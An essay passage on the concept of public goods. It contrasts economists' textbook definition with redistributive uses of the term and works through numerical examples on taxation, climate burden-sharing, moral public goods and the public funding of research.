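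Kaul and Mendoza use fair distribution to assess public goods, not to define them. The editors write that publicness in decision-making and distribution "does not form part of the definition of a public good". The siren is therefore a public good even if the committee runs it unfairly. This is practical, since a resident can complain that a public good is unfair without first arguing about whether it is a public good. But Kaul and Mendoza supply only part of the redistributive sense, because they ask whether everyone can have a good and don't address whether everyone should.

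### Building a purpose into the definition

June Sekera, who leads the Public Goods Initiative, wants a new definition for openly political reasons. In *A Brief History of Public Goods*, she complains that Samuelson's definition reduces public goods to a "market failure" and that students therefore learn to see government as a problem. In another post for Demos, written after the 2013 US federal government shutdown, she called for "a politics of public goods" that would give progressives a shared vocabulary.

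In these posts Sekera describes public goods as the goods and services that government produces. She prefers Musgrave's view to Samuelson's. Musgrave drew on European writers who thought a political process had to replace the market in allocating public goods, and in 1983 he called Samuelson's formulation "somewhat of a scholastic exercise". On Sekera's account, government is the provider by definition, and taxation follows from whatever voters collectively choose to supply.

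Defining a public good as anything that government produces cannot help voters decide what government should produce. Under that definition, cigarettes from a state-owned tobacco company would be public goods, but water from a private company would not be, however badly people needed it. Calling housing a public good would also give a government no reason to start building houses.

The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman instead defines public goods in the "moral and political sense" as basic necessities, such as water, housing, health care and education, which people must have before they can do much else. He set out the idea in the lead essay for a *Boston Review* forum on public goods in autumn 2017 and developed it further in *Constructing Citizenship* (Rahman 2018). He draws on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, which concerns what people need to flourish. Someone without clean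 water at home, for example, will find it harder to stay healthy, hold down a job or look after a child.

Rahman adds that because people can't do without these goods, whoever controls the supply can impose terms on them. Political theorists in the republican tradition call such unchecked power "domination". Rahman's example is Flint, Michigan, where residents had running water but little control over the state-appointed officials in charge of it. Those officials changed the city's water supply and failed to treat the new water with anticorrosion agents, and lead contaminated the drinking water of the mostly African American city.

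Clean water in Flint shows how Rahman's definition differs from Kaul and Mendoza's. During the crisis it was not available to everyone, so by Kaul and Mendoza's definition it was not de facto public. Rahman would still call it a public good, which is the basis of his complaint.

He also describes ways of excluding people without refusing them outright. Officials can make it hard to sign up for a benefit. A city can hand a service to private investors, who need it to earn revenue. A state can open its schools to everyone and still draw district boundaries that keep poor children out of the good ones.

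In his closing reply to the forum, which Demos also published, Rahman uses "publicness" to mark goods so vital that they call for openness, access and democratic control. He treats state provision as one tool among several. Another is public utility regulation, which American reformers developed in the late nineteenth century to stop private companies from abusing their control over necessities. A third is a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones. A rule that forbids a water company to refuse customers needs little tax money, while a public option may need a great deal. Calling water a public good in Rahman's sense therefore implies that a public authority should oversee the terms of access, but not that taxes should fund the supply.

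The political theorist Michael Hardt replied in the forum that a choice between public and private leaves out other possibilities. He favours the commons, meaning resources that are open to all and that people govern together. Rahman answered that he was also drawn to the commons.

Donald Cohen and Allen Mikaelian argue in *The Privatization of Everything* (2021) that the public should define public goods. In Salon's *Privatize this! How we lost control of America's public goods*, Cohen notes that health care is a private good by the textbook definition, and he thinks people then conclude that the market should decide who gets it. If health care is a public good, he says, "then we get to say that everyone should have it".

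Cohen's use of the term seems to require that some goods are public whatever voters have decided so far. He calls child care in the United States "a fully privatized public good", and voters there have not made it available to everyone, so something other than a vote must make it public. His usual reason is that everyone needs the good and that other people benefit when everyone has it. The redistributive sense could also mean that a good becomes public when voters decide that everyone should have it. But then libraries would stop being public goods if voters closed them, and nobody could object that the town had lost one.

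Cohen accepts that private firms often design and build infrastructure, but he wants the public to keep control of it. In 2008 investors paid Chicago $1.16 billion for a 75-year contract to run its parking meters. By 2019 they had made a $500 million profit, with 64 years left on the contract. Cohen thinks the price was about $1 billion too low, but he cares more about the loss of control, since the city must now buy back parking spaces if it wants to replace them with a bus lane.

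Cohen is blunter about taxation than the others. Someone has to pay for every service, and "if it's not a tax it's a toll". Most drivers pay no toll on the way to the grocery store because taxes pay for the road. Kansas City chose to fund its buses the same way and made them free to ride. Cohen thinks voters should be able to make that choice for any good, regardless of how economists classify it.

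### Parks and solidarity

Parks are a hard case for both the textbook definition and any definition based on necessities, because a city could fence most of its parks and charge admission, and people can survive without them. In *Public Goods and Social Justice*, the political theorist Margaret Kohn uses parks to test the main theories of public goods, which she sorts into market-failure, normative and democratic approaches. She concludes that none of them explains why parks should be public.

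Her classification fits much of the debate. Samuelson's theory is a market-failure approach, and Cohen's appeal to what the public decides is a democratic one. The ethicist Richard Dees takes a clearly normative approach, defining "normative public goods" as goods that ought to be treated as if they were public. He wants public health to cover more than the goods that meet the economic definition.

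Kohn calls her theory "solidarism". She argues that people in modern societies increasingly depend on one another, and that this creates benefits and burdens which they do not share fairly. Suppose a town grows around a factory. Landowners get rich as property prices rise, while workers move into crowded flats and lose the fields where their children played. Nobody has broken the law or cheated, but some people have gained at the expense of others. Kohn sees public goods as compensation for the harms of urbanisation and industrialisation, so a park is part of what the workers are owed.

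On this view, the state should provide the park, and taxes make those who gained from the town's growth share their gains. A landowner who never visits the park can't avoid the tax by saying he gets nothing from the park, because he owes the tax for what he has already received. But he would pay nothing under the Lindahl prices that economists use for public goods.

Even if the workers deserve compensation, the town could pay it in cash. Left libertarians, according to Kohn, think such compensation should consist only of individual benefits. She argues for building shared infrastructure instead, for three reasons she calls solidarity, decommodification (taking something out of the market so that people don't have to buy it) and politics. Cash might let each family buy a day at a private garden, but it wouldn't give them a place where rich and poor residents meet on equal terms, or where anyone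 can gather to protest.

Avigail Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, had already criticised theories that rely on solidarity to justify goods such as national parks. She objects that they ignore divided societies, treat people's preferences as morally harmless and assume that nothing else matters morally. The objection about division is the most difficult for Kohn. Citizens who distrust one another may refuse to pay for a shared park, and they may avoid each other once it opens. But Kohn's argument from unfair burdens still gives the town a reason to compensate the workers, even if residents feel no solidarity. Her argument for providing a park rather than cash depends more on people using the park together.

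### The political choice behind excludability

The best argument for the newer usage is that excludability often depends on what governments decide, as it does with locked cars. Patents and copyright let people charge for knowledge that would otherwise be free to use. Similarly, Woolley notes that many people might have thought it impossible to charge drivers for using the streets of a big city until London introduced its congestion charge.

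The economist Bryan Caplan criticizes the newer usage, but one of his arguments supports this point. In *The Continua of Excludability and Rivalry*, published on Bet On It, he argues that almost nothing is completely excludable or completely nonexcludable. A software company can keep out some people who haven't paid by adding a little security, and more of them by spending more. Whether a good counts as excludable therefore depends on how much effort someone is willing to put into excluding people.

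Suppose a seaside town fences its beach and starts selling tickets. An economist would then correctly classify the beach as excludable. If the council cites this classification as a reason to sell the beach to a hotel, it is treating the result of its own decision as a fact of nature. Kaul and colleagues say the same mistake appears in many textbooks, where the observation that a good is rival and excludable leads to the conclusion that it ought to be private. This makes the political choice of which goods to make public look technical, and it leaves the state to supply "market rejects".

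This is a fair objection to the inference but a weaker one to the definition. Calling school meals a private good does not imply that poor children should go without them. Policy also does not decide every case. No law could make it affordable for a company to charge people for clean air, or let two patients share the same hip replacement. Where the law does decide, as with the town's beach, this shows only that the town has a choice. The conclusion that everyone should be able to swim there requires a further premise about what people are owed.

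### Confusion and equivocation

Economists object to the newer usage mainly because it confuses people. According to a post on Econlib, when an economist says that education is not a public good, many people think he is denying that state schools exist or saying that education is bad.

Woolley traces the confusion between public goods and public provision back to Samuelson, who titled his 1954 theory of public goods "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Kaul and her co-editors also blame the standard definition for the belief that the state must supply public goods, but Kaul wants to redefine the term, while Woolley wants to teach less about it. In *Public Goods and Pedagogy*, published on Bet On It, Caplan would drop the term from undergraduate courses and talk about externalities instead.

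The complaint applies most directly to Sekera, who identifies public goods with what government produces, and less to Rahman, who allows for private providers.

A more serious worry is that people will switch between meanings in the middle of an argument. In a 2015 post on Econlib, Caplan used the phrase "demagogic equivocation" for Woolley's point that "public good" makes things sound both desirable and fit for government action. Consider this argument:

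1. Housing is a public good.
2. Markets undersupply public goods.
3. Therefore markets undersupply housing.

The first line is true only in the newer sense, because a landlord can easily exclude a tenant who doesn't pay. The second line is about nonexcludable goods. The conclusion may be true, since planning rules or monopoly might limit building, but this argument doesn't support it.

Rahman and Cohen can reply that they state their own definitions and openly contrast them with the textbook one. This answers the charge of equivocation as long as they do not rely on the textbook's conclusions. Rahman comes close to doing so when he writes that public goods generate positive spillovers, because a reader may take this as evidence that markets undersupply them. Spillovers can be a reason to subsidise a good, but someone has to show that they exist and that people would otherwise buy too little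 of the good.

Woolley also thinks economists like the term because it seems to turn arguments about fairness into arguments about efficiency. Suppose many people would be glad if a poor woman called Lois became better off. Their gladness is nonrival and nonexcludable, so helping Lois looks like a public good in the textbook sense. An economist could then recommend taxing people to help her without claiming it would be fair.

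Woolley replies that the value judgement has only moved. Write each person's well-being as

$$W_i = a_{i1}U_1 + a_{i2}U_2 + \dots + a_{in}U_n$$

where $U_j$ is what person $j$ gets from their own consumption and $a_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ cares about it. If the weights that everyone places on any one person add up to 1, the sum of everyone's well-being is simply $U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n$. Samuelson's condition then recommends the redistribution that a utilitarian would choose. If everyone cared only about whoever was worst off, it would recommend what a follower of John Rawls would choose. The economist has avoided asking how society should weigh people's interests, but now has to find out how much people care about each other.

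Woolley doubts that people care enough about others to explain the amount of redistribution in rich countries. She quotes Adam Smith's remark that a humane European would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. She thinks it more honest to defend redistribution in terms of fairness or politics. Most defenders of the newer usage could agree with her on this, since they want to argue about fairness openly, but they disagree with her about whether to call the result a public good.

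### Necessities, income and shared life

The political theorist Jacob Levy accepts that people need food and housing, but doubts that this makes them public goods. In his reply to Rahman in the Boston Review, he separates four kinds of good that he thinks Rahman runs together:

| Levy's term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Nonexcludable, nonrival goods that people enjoy separately | Clean air |
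| Social goods | Goods that improve as more people use them | Telephones, a bus network |
| Communal goods | Things that affirm a group's shared identity | A monument, a graduation ceremony |
| Necessities and dignity goods | Ordinary goods that people need to survive or to appear in public without shame | Food, decent clothes |

Each kind calls for a different response. More passengers can justify running more buses, and more frequent buses attract more passengers, so a bus service may need help to reach a useful size. A graduation ceremony needs no such help, and asking students what they would pay for a ticket would be an odd way to judge it. Levy takes the idea of dignity goods from Adam Smith, who observed that a poor labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt and leather shoes.

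Levy argues that people who lack necessities usually lack money, so food, clothing and housing could remain ordinary consumer goods if everyone had enough income. He also denies that hunger is mainly a civic problem, since it harms someone as a person, and no more as a citizen than as a neighbour or a member of a family or congregation. He worries that if people come to see the state as the source of everything they need, they will find it harder to challenge its monuments and ceremonies. He points out that someone who wants the town to remove a Confederate statue is not trying to deprive a neighbour of food.

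Levy's case for income works well for shoes, because a customer who dislikes one shop can go to another, but it works badly where a single supplier controls a network. Extra income would have let a family in Flint buy bottled water, but it would not have given them another supplier of tap water or made officials treat the water. Levy limits his claim to "a basically functional market economy", and there is little market for tap water in a city with one water system. Rahman's point about domination still holds here, though the remedy may be a strict regulator rather than free water.

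Levy's distinctions also help to explain Kohn's case for parks. Levy agrees that cash cannot replace communal goods, because their purpose is to affirm shared membership. If a park does that, he has no reason to prefer a payment to each household. But he would expect people to argue about whose community the park celebrates, and he would reject any claim that it is as urgent as food and shelter.

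### What the word adds

One way to test the newer usage is to restate each argument without the phrase "public good". Rahman could say that everyone needs water and that nobody should be at the mercy of its suppliers. Cohen could say that everyone should have health care and that voters should be free to provide it. Both arguments are at least as clear this way, and readers are less likely to confuse them with the textbook sense. Sekera could say "public services", although she would lose some of the rhetorical force she wants.

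Kaul and Mendoza would lose slightly more by switching to "universal access". Their two definitions make it easy to say that a patented process could be open to everyone but is not, or that a school is open to everyone although it does not have to be. "Universal access" would describe the school but not the patented process.

Kohn's argument changes most, because "public" describes how people use a park as well as who should have access to it. Giving every family a private garden might satisfy an argument from need, and making the gardens the same size might satisfy an argument from equality, but people would still have no place to meet. Deborah Chasman and Joshua Cohen, who edited the *Boston Review* issue, report a related view from several contributors, that defining and providing public goods helps to turn a collection of individuals into a public. This empirical claim is more plausible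 for a park or a school than for a water pipe. Even in Kohn's argument, though, "shared" or Levy's "communal" would be less ambiguous.

In the redistributive sense, calling something a "public good" is usually the conclusion of an argument. By Dees's definition, it means that the good ought to be treated as public, which still has to be justified. The justification determines what the state should do. If a town provides school meals because some children are hungry, it could give poor families cash or vouchers and charge everyone else. If it objects to rich and poor children eating different food, it must offer them all the same meal, though it could still charge according to income. If it fears that a single catering company will exploit parents, it could regulate the company's prices. If it wants children from different families to get to know one another, it has to have them eat in the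 same room.

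## Where the two senses overlap and where they conflict

A good can be public in the allocative sense even when paying for it makes the distribution of income less fair. Suppose two neighbours, one rich and one poor, live on an unlit lane. A streetlight would be nonexcludable and cost 100. The rich neighbour would pay up to 90 for it and the poor one up to 30, so neither will buy it alone. Together they value it at 120, so it is worth buying.

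If the council charges each neighbour 50, the rich one ends up 40 better off and the poor one 20 worse off. The light is still efficient, because the gain exceeds the loss. But if a given sum matters more than twice as much to the poor neighbour as to the rich one, his loss of 20 outweighs her gain of 40, and someone who cares about fair shares should prefer the dark lane. Taxing the rich neighbour 75 and the poor one 25 removes the conflict, because she ends up 15 better off and he ends up 5 better off. Like Lindahl prices, these taxes are proportional to what the light is worth to each neighbour. Neither neighbour loses as long as the poor one pays between 10 and 30 and the rich one pays the rest, but efficiency does not determine where in that range his share should fall.

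A hip replacement is the opposite case. It is excludable and rival. Suppose it costs 100 and the patient could pay only 60. If she goes without, the market has not failed in the allocative sense, because the operation costs more than anyone would pay for it. Providing it free takes 100 from taxpayers to give her something she values at 60.

The state therefore needs a distributive reason to pay. Let $w$ be the weight on the patient's gain, with a weight of 1 on taxpayers' money. The operation is justified if

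$$60w \geq 100, \quad \text{so} \quad w \geq 1.67.$$

Charging her part of the cost makes this harder. If she pays 20, she gains only 40 and taxpayers still pay 80, so the weight must be at least 2. A weight above 1 is plausible if she offers only 60 because she is poor. A richer patient might pay far more for relief from the same pain.

### Measuring who benefits

These examples assume that the council knows what the light is worth to each neighbour. For services that people use one at a time, researchers can at least count the users. *Revisiting Global Poverty Reduction* (2023) combines what governments spend on each service with the share that different income groups receive. It also tests whether the results change when the quality of services varies. Although the paper calls these services "public goods", its method works best when they are excludable, because nobody keeps a register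 of the people who walk under a streetlight as a school does of its pupils.

Everyone on the lane gets the same light, but not necessarily the same benefit in money. In 1970 the economists Henry Aaron and Martin McGuire showed that estimates of who gains from public goods depend heavily on how much an extra pound is worth to rich and poor people.

Suppose the rich neighbour earns three times as much as the poor one, and the light adds equally to their wellbeing. A statistician wants to divide the light's £100 cost between them as a measure of how much each benefits. An equal split assigns £50 to each. If an extra pound is worth a third as much to the rich neighbour, she would give up three times as much money for the same wellbeing, so the split is £75 to £25. If the value of an extra pound falls with the square of income, it is worth a ninth as much to her, and the split is £90 to £10.

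Suppose the poor neighbour pays a tax of 25. He gains 25 on the first assumption, breaks even on the second, and loses 15 on the third. The same light and tax can therefore look like help for the poor or a subsidy to the rich, and even complete data on who walks down the lane would not settle which it is.

### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

Some economists think a government can largely avoid this problem by deciding on public goods and fair shares separately. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (2004), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that, in basic cases, a government should not relax environmental rules on the grounds that they fall hardest on the poor. It can instead pair the rules with a change in income tax that cancels their effect on distribution.

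For the streetlight, this means raising taxes by 90 at the rich neighbour's income and by 30 at the poor neighbour's. Each is then as well off as before, and the council has 120 to buy a light that costs 100. It can give the remaining 20 to whichever neighbour it likes. The change does not discourage work, because someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one pays 60 more in tax but also gets 60 more in benefit from the light. The council can therefore buy the light on efficiency grounds and let the tax system deal with inequality.

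This approach can only balance gains and losses between income groups. A blind neighbour on the lower income would still pay 30 for a light she cannot use. The approach also depends on the government actually changing the tax. If the council charges each neighbour 50 and changes nothing else, the possibility of a fairer tax does not help the poor neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Dani Rodrik on governments' failure to compensate people who lost from free-trade agreements. Kaplow accepts that real policies will often change the distribution of income, but still thinks it useful to analyse them as if they did not. That is a reasonable way to separate two questions, but it does not justify a project whose losers will not be compensated.

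The same reasoning would seem to favor cash over the free hip replacement if the government could get the cash to the right people. The patient values the operation at 60, so she would rather have 80 in cash, and taxpayers would save 20. A weight of 1.67 makes the operation better than nothing, but not better than cash. But if the government offers 80 to anyone with a painful hip, many people whose hips barely hurt will apply, and a doctor can look for arthritis but cannot easily measure pain. Few people would have an operation they did not need, so free surgery can reach people whom a cash payment would miss, even though it gives each of them less than the same money would.

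### When the cheapest producer is poor

In *Burden Sharing in Climate Change Policy*, Agnar Sandmo (2007) agrees that a national government should set environmental taxes at the efficient level and use income tax and social security to protect the poor. He doubts that this works internationally, because no world government can tax rich countries and compensate poor ones.

Kaul and colleagues describe his model of a rich country and a poor one that share a global public good, such as a stable climate. Suppose one unit of climate protection is worth 20 to the rich country and 4 to the poor one. Producing it costs 16 in the rich country and 10 in the poor one, perhaps because replacing old power stations is cheaper there. The gains after costs are as follows.

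| Who produces the unit | Rich country | Poor country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor country, with no transfer | +20 | −6 | +14 |
| The rich country | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| The poor country, with a payment of 12 from the rich one | +8 | +6 | +14 |

Producing the unit where it is cheapest gives the largest total, but without a payment the poor country has to cut its consumption to protect the climate for everyone. If the rich country pays it 12, both do better than if the rich country had produced the unit itself. If no payment is possible and a given sum matters more than 1.6 times as much to the poor country, the rich country should produce the unit at the higher cost. *Global public economics* (2006) likewise concludes, in general terms, that if the aim is to favour equality and there are no transfers, a poor country should bear less of the burden than it would if production took place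 where it is cheapest.

Sandmo suggests two ways to make the transfers. An international agency could collect a carbon tax at the same rate everywhere and share the revenue according to national income. Alternatively, a treaty could give poor countries more emission permits than they need and let them sell the surplus to rich ones. If neither is politically possible, a lower carbon tax in poor countries would protect them but raise the total cost of cutting emissions.

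Sandmo adds that although all countries share the same climate, they would not benefit equally from protecting it, since rising seas would harm Bangladesh far more than most. He also reports an objection that neither sense of "public good" captures. When Norway planned to meet part of its emissions target by buying permits from developing countries, some environmentalists accused it of buying its way out of a moral obligation. They could have held that view even if every seller gained from the trade.

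### Poverty relief as a public good

The two senses can support the same policy if the people paying care about reducing other people's poverty as well as what they get for themselves. According to *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, an article published by the research organisation Forethought in February 2026, the economist Milton Friedman was probably the first to see why. In 1962 he wrote, "I am distressed by the sight of poverty; I am benefited by its alleviation". He would benefit equally if someone else paid, so each person may be willing to give only if others do. Friedman thought that public pressure could solve this problem in a small community but not in a large, impersonal one.

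Harold Hochman and James Rodgers argued in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969) that a transfer from rich to poor can leave the rich better off too, if they care about the poor. Lester Thurow went further in 1971 and treated the distribution of income as a pure public good, because everyone in a society lives with the same one. Woolley's example of Lois relies on similar reasoning. This reasoning implies that charity will relieve too little poverty if donors wait for one another to give.

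The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such things "moral public goods" and illustrates them with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles receive about 90 per cent of all income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their welfare.

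A coin is therefore worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But the noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself, so he keeps his coin, because giving it away would bring him only a hundredth of a coin's worth of satisfaction. If the king taxes every noble one coin, the peasants receive a thousand coins. Each noble then votes for the tax because he gets ten coins' worth of satisfaction for the one he pays.

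How high a tax would he choose? If $x$ is a noble's income and $p$ a peasant's, measured in units of a peasant's original income, each noble wants to maximise

$$\ln x + \ln p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1{,}000x + 1{,}000{,}000p = 11{,}000{,}000.$$

The best outcome for a noble is an equal split of the kingdom's income between the two classes. A 45 per cent tax achieves this, leaving him 5,500 of his original 10,000 and raising each peasant's income from 1 to 5.5. Christiano says the nobles would prefer a 90 per cent tax to none, but they roughly break even at that rate. A noble keeps 1,000 and a peasant has 10, so the product of their incomes is 10,000, the same as without the tax. Christiano thinks the argument supports taking something like 30 to 70 per cent for redistribution, not 99 per cent.

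He was arguing against the libertarian David Friedman's claim that if nearly everyone wants to feed a hungry man, someone will do so without the state. That may be true of one hungry man, but in the kingdom, a noble who gave away everything he had would raise the peasants' combined income by only 1 per cent.

### How many people must share the preference

The argument is strongest when all the nobles care about the peasants. Suppose only some do, and they agree to tax only themselves. If 200 nobles each give a coin, each gets two coins' worth of satisfaction, but if only 50 do, each gets half a coin's worth. The agreement is worthwhile only if more than 100 nobles join.

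| Nobles who care and join | Share of income each would choose to give | Peasant's income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 500 | 40% | 3 |
| 200 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 100 or fewer | 0% | 1 |

If 200 of the thousand nobles care, they would gain even more from a tax on all the nobles, but the other 800 would lose money. Christiano is willing to let the most selfish people lose a little, which is easier to accept when they are a few exceptions than when they are four-fifths of the people paying. A tax on all the nobles might still be right because the peasants need the money so much more, but the case for it would rest on fairness rather than mutual benefit.

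The nobles must also care about what happens to the peasants, not just about being generous. Forethought classifies the warm glow of giving as a private good because only the giver enjoys it. Someone who donates for that feeling has no reason to want a tax on everyone else.

Forethought extends Christiano's argument to a future in which advanced AI has made people so rich that each of a million people owns a galaxy. Each can spend it on something only they want, such as simulated copies of themselves, or on something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy spent on their private project a thousand times as much as one spent on the shared project, so anyone acting alone spends everything on the private project. If they all switch, each person benefits from a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off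 by their own standards.

The number of people who share the preference must exceed the ratio between the two values. In this example, a thousand people could just break even, so the agreement would work even if most of the million did not care. In another Forethought example, people value their private projects five billion times as much, and the shared good gets nothing unless about five billion people take part. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible. It concludes that power should be widely distributed and that governments should be able to tax people for goods they jointly value.

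It recommends taxes because voluntary agreements fail even when the gains are large. It models a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent of people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent of the private one, each signatory would pay $1 and receive a benefit worth $900. Yet the contract has only a 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding, because each person hopes that enough others will sign. The bonus in Tabarrok's dominant assurance contracts would do little to help, since people would still be tempted to free ride on a contract that succeeds.

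These results assume that people value every extra unit of both goods as much as the last. Forethought acknowledges that people today don't seem to behave this way. People who learn that a charity does far more good per pound than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If people spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared causes whatever the price, coordination doesn't change how much they spend. This weakens the case for large transfers more than any doubt about how many people care, because even if everyone wanted to reduce poverty, they might not want to pay more when others pay too.

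People may also prefer to help a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a billion nationalists each value a benefit to their own nation a hundred times as much as a benefit that all ten billion people value. So cooperating with fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to each of them as cooperating with the whole world. The same reasoning could lead people to support generous poverty relief at home and very little foreign aid, even though the poorest people live abroad.

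A widely shared preference can also be bad. Forethought gives the example of people who join together to punish wrongdoers excessively. Their satisfaction would be as nonexcludable as a noble's gladness that the peasants have eaten, and it would count in the same way under the allocative argument. Under that argument, the peasants would also get less food if the nobles stopped caring about them, however hungry the peasants were. Someone who thinks the peasants are owed food would not accept that their share should depend on the nobles' feelings.

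## Research as a public good

A research finding is closer to a textbook public good than poverty relief is, because its value does not depend on anyone's sympathy. If a chemist discovers that an alloy withstands great heat, every engine maker who hears of the discovery can use it without using it up. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science" and the Balance between Private Property* (David, 2003) quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of a shared idea to a candle that lights another without growing dimmer.

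The modern case for funding such findings with taxes comes from two American economists. Richard Nelson made it in a 1959 article on basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended it to invention in general.

### Why firms invest too little

Arrow argued that private companies would spend too little on research because it is risky, they can capture only part of the value of their findings, and using a finding again costs nothing extra.

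A company cannot easily insure itself against a failed project, because an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Arrow compared this to fire insurance, which insurers limit to the value of the goods so that owners have no reason to burn them. A large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many small projects at once, but Arrow thought this was only a partial solution.

Findings are also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. A patent helps by letting the inventor reveal the finding and still charge for its use, but no patent could cover everything that follows from it. If the discovery about the alloy prompts someone else to test related metals, that person has used the discovery and ought to pay for it, as should anyone who benefits from the results. Economists use the term "appropriability"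 for the share of an innovation's value that its maker can capture.

Basic research suffers most, because other researchers are its main users. A company can often profit from it only by withholding the results, which slows everyone's work. It is also hard to predict who will use the results. Wallace Carothers's work on long-chain molecules at DuPont, one of Nelson's examples, began with no practical aim and led to nylon. A chemical company with many product lines could expect to sell something that came from such work, but a company that makes only one product could not.

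Arrow also showed that even a perfect patent would leave some worthwhile inventions unmade. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at a price of £p, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from £60 to £40. Before the invention, competing firms sell 40 units at £60. The inventor can charge them a royalty of £20 a unit and earn £800, but at any higher royalty they would go back to the old method. If everyone could use the invention free, the price would fall to £40, buyers would take 60 units, and they would gain £1,000. If the invention costs £900 to develop, it is worth having, but nobody would develop it for profit.

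A monopolist has even less reason to invent, because the new profits replace old ones. In this example it would earn £400 before the invention and £900 after it, so it would spend at most £500 on the invention.

Competition can also cause companies to spend too much on research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes firms that redesign a product mainly to take customers from a rival, and firms that race to file a patent a week earlier. In both cases the company gains mostly at others' expense. The report cites work by Charles Jones and John Williams, who found that companies still invest too little overall unless interest rates are very high and extra funding adds little to knowledge. Total spending can therefore be too low even while companies duplicate each other's work on profitable drugs.

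### When a patent shuts out a user

Arrow's argument combines two problems that an example can separate. Suppose the tests on the alloy cost £7 million and copying the results is free. An aircraft company values the results at £8 million, and an oven maker values them at £3 million. A patent lets the inventor fully control who uses the results, but he has to charge everyone the same price.

| How the research is funded | Who uses it | Revenue | Net gain |
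|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, at a price of £8 million | Aircraft company | £8 million | £1 million |
| Patent, at a price of £3 million | Nobody, since sales would not cover the cost | £6 million expected | None |
| Taxes, with free access | Both companies | None | £4 million |

The inventor charges £8 million, so the oven maker goes without something that would have cost nothing to provide. The £3 million loss comes from nonrivalry alone, because the inventor can exclude anyone who does not pay. In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson called this argument for public science persuasive by itself.

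If there were no patents and nobody could keep the results secret, the aircraft company would still pay £7 million for the tests, because they are worth £8 million to it, and the oven maker would copy the results. Nonexcludability would do no harm in this case. But if the tests cost £9 million, neither company would pay for them alone, and a patent holder could earn at most £8 million. So nobody would run the tests, although they are worth £11 million in total.

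A patent holder could solve both problems by charging the aircraft company £8 million and the oven maker £3 million, as Demsetz pointed out for nonrival goods in general. But the patent holder would have to know how much each buyer was willing to pay, and stop the oven maker from reselling the results to the aircraft company for £4 million.

Public funding has its own costs. Taxes discourage some useful activity, so raising £7 million costs the economy more than £7 million. In the example, free access is still better than the patent unless raising each pound of tax wastes more than about 43 pence. Officials also have to guess what the results will be worth. If the two companies valued them at only £4 million and £2 million, an inventor who relied on a patent would not take on the project, but a government that misjudged their value might fund it at a net loss of £1 million.

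### Grants, patents, prizes and tax credits

A grant pays for research in advance and can require researchers to publish the results. In *Public Funding of Universities*, Toivanen (2026) divides such money into base funding, which a university receives regardless of what it plans to study next, and competitive funding for particular projects. Competitions direct money to promising ideas and give professors with permanent jobs a reason to keep doing research. Base funding lets people pursue slow and uncertain work, and without it hardly anyone would be there to enter the competitions.

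The weakness of a grant is that researchers receive the money before they produce results. C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, described a similar problem in a comment on Arrow's chapter. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps asked aircraft companies to build prototypes at their own expense and gave the winner a production contract. Once developing an aircraft or missile cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, no company could take that risk, so the Air Force began choosing among drawings and paying for development. Companies promised too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals. Arrow thought the prospect of further contracts would partly restrain such behaviour.

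A prize, like the old prototype contests, pays only for success. A government could offer £9 million for reliable data on the alloy and then publish the data so that the oven maker could use them too. But the researchers would need to raise money for the work first. The government would also have to know what to ask for, and nobody could have known to offer Carothers a prize for nylon before he started.

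Tax credits let companies choose the projects. Suppose the alloy tests cost £9 million and the government refunds 20 per cent. The tests then cost a company £7.2 million, so an inventor with a patent would run them and sell the results to the aircraft company for £8 million. The country would spend £9 million on something that only one company uses, for a net loss of £1 million. If the aircraft company did the tests itself and the oven maker copied them, the same credit would produce a net gain of £2 million. A tax credit therefore works best when the company that receives it cannot stop others from using its findings.

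Patents require no public money for the research itself and leave the risk with the inventor, but they can obstruct later research. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a basic scientific finding, a mistake he admitted in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson 2006). One American patent covered an antibody that recognises stem cells by binding to a molecule on their surface, and any other antibody that binds to that molecule. This in effect gave the owner control of the molecule, which was mainly useful for further research. A patent on a finished drug makes patients pay more for it, but a patent on a research tool may prevent other scientists from developing the drug at all.

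### Rewards for being first

Much of an academic scientist's reward is reputation. Under what economists call the priority system, the first person to publish a discovery gets the credit, which leads to better jobs, further grants and prizes. David observes that the second scientist to report a result gets little for it, while a second miner who digs up a ton of coal earns about as much as the first. Scientists therefore have a reason to reveal their findings quickly, whereas a company that hopes to sell a finding has a reason to hide it.

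A university salary, often tied to teaching, protects scientists from the risk that a project will fail, and the prospect of credit gives them a reason to work hard on it. Since other scientists judge which discoveries matter, researchers also have an incentive to choose problems whose solutions will help their colleagues. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) contrasted the scientific community with the "technological community", which seeks private income from discoveries. They concluded that open science would continue to need public subsidies. The system rewards scientists for giving away their results, so they cannot sell those results to pay for their laboratories.

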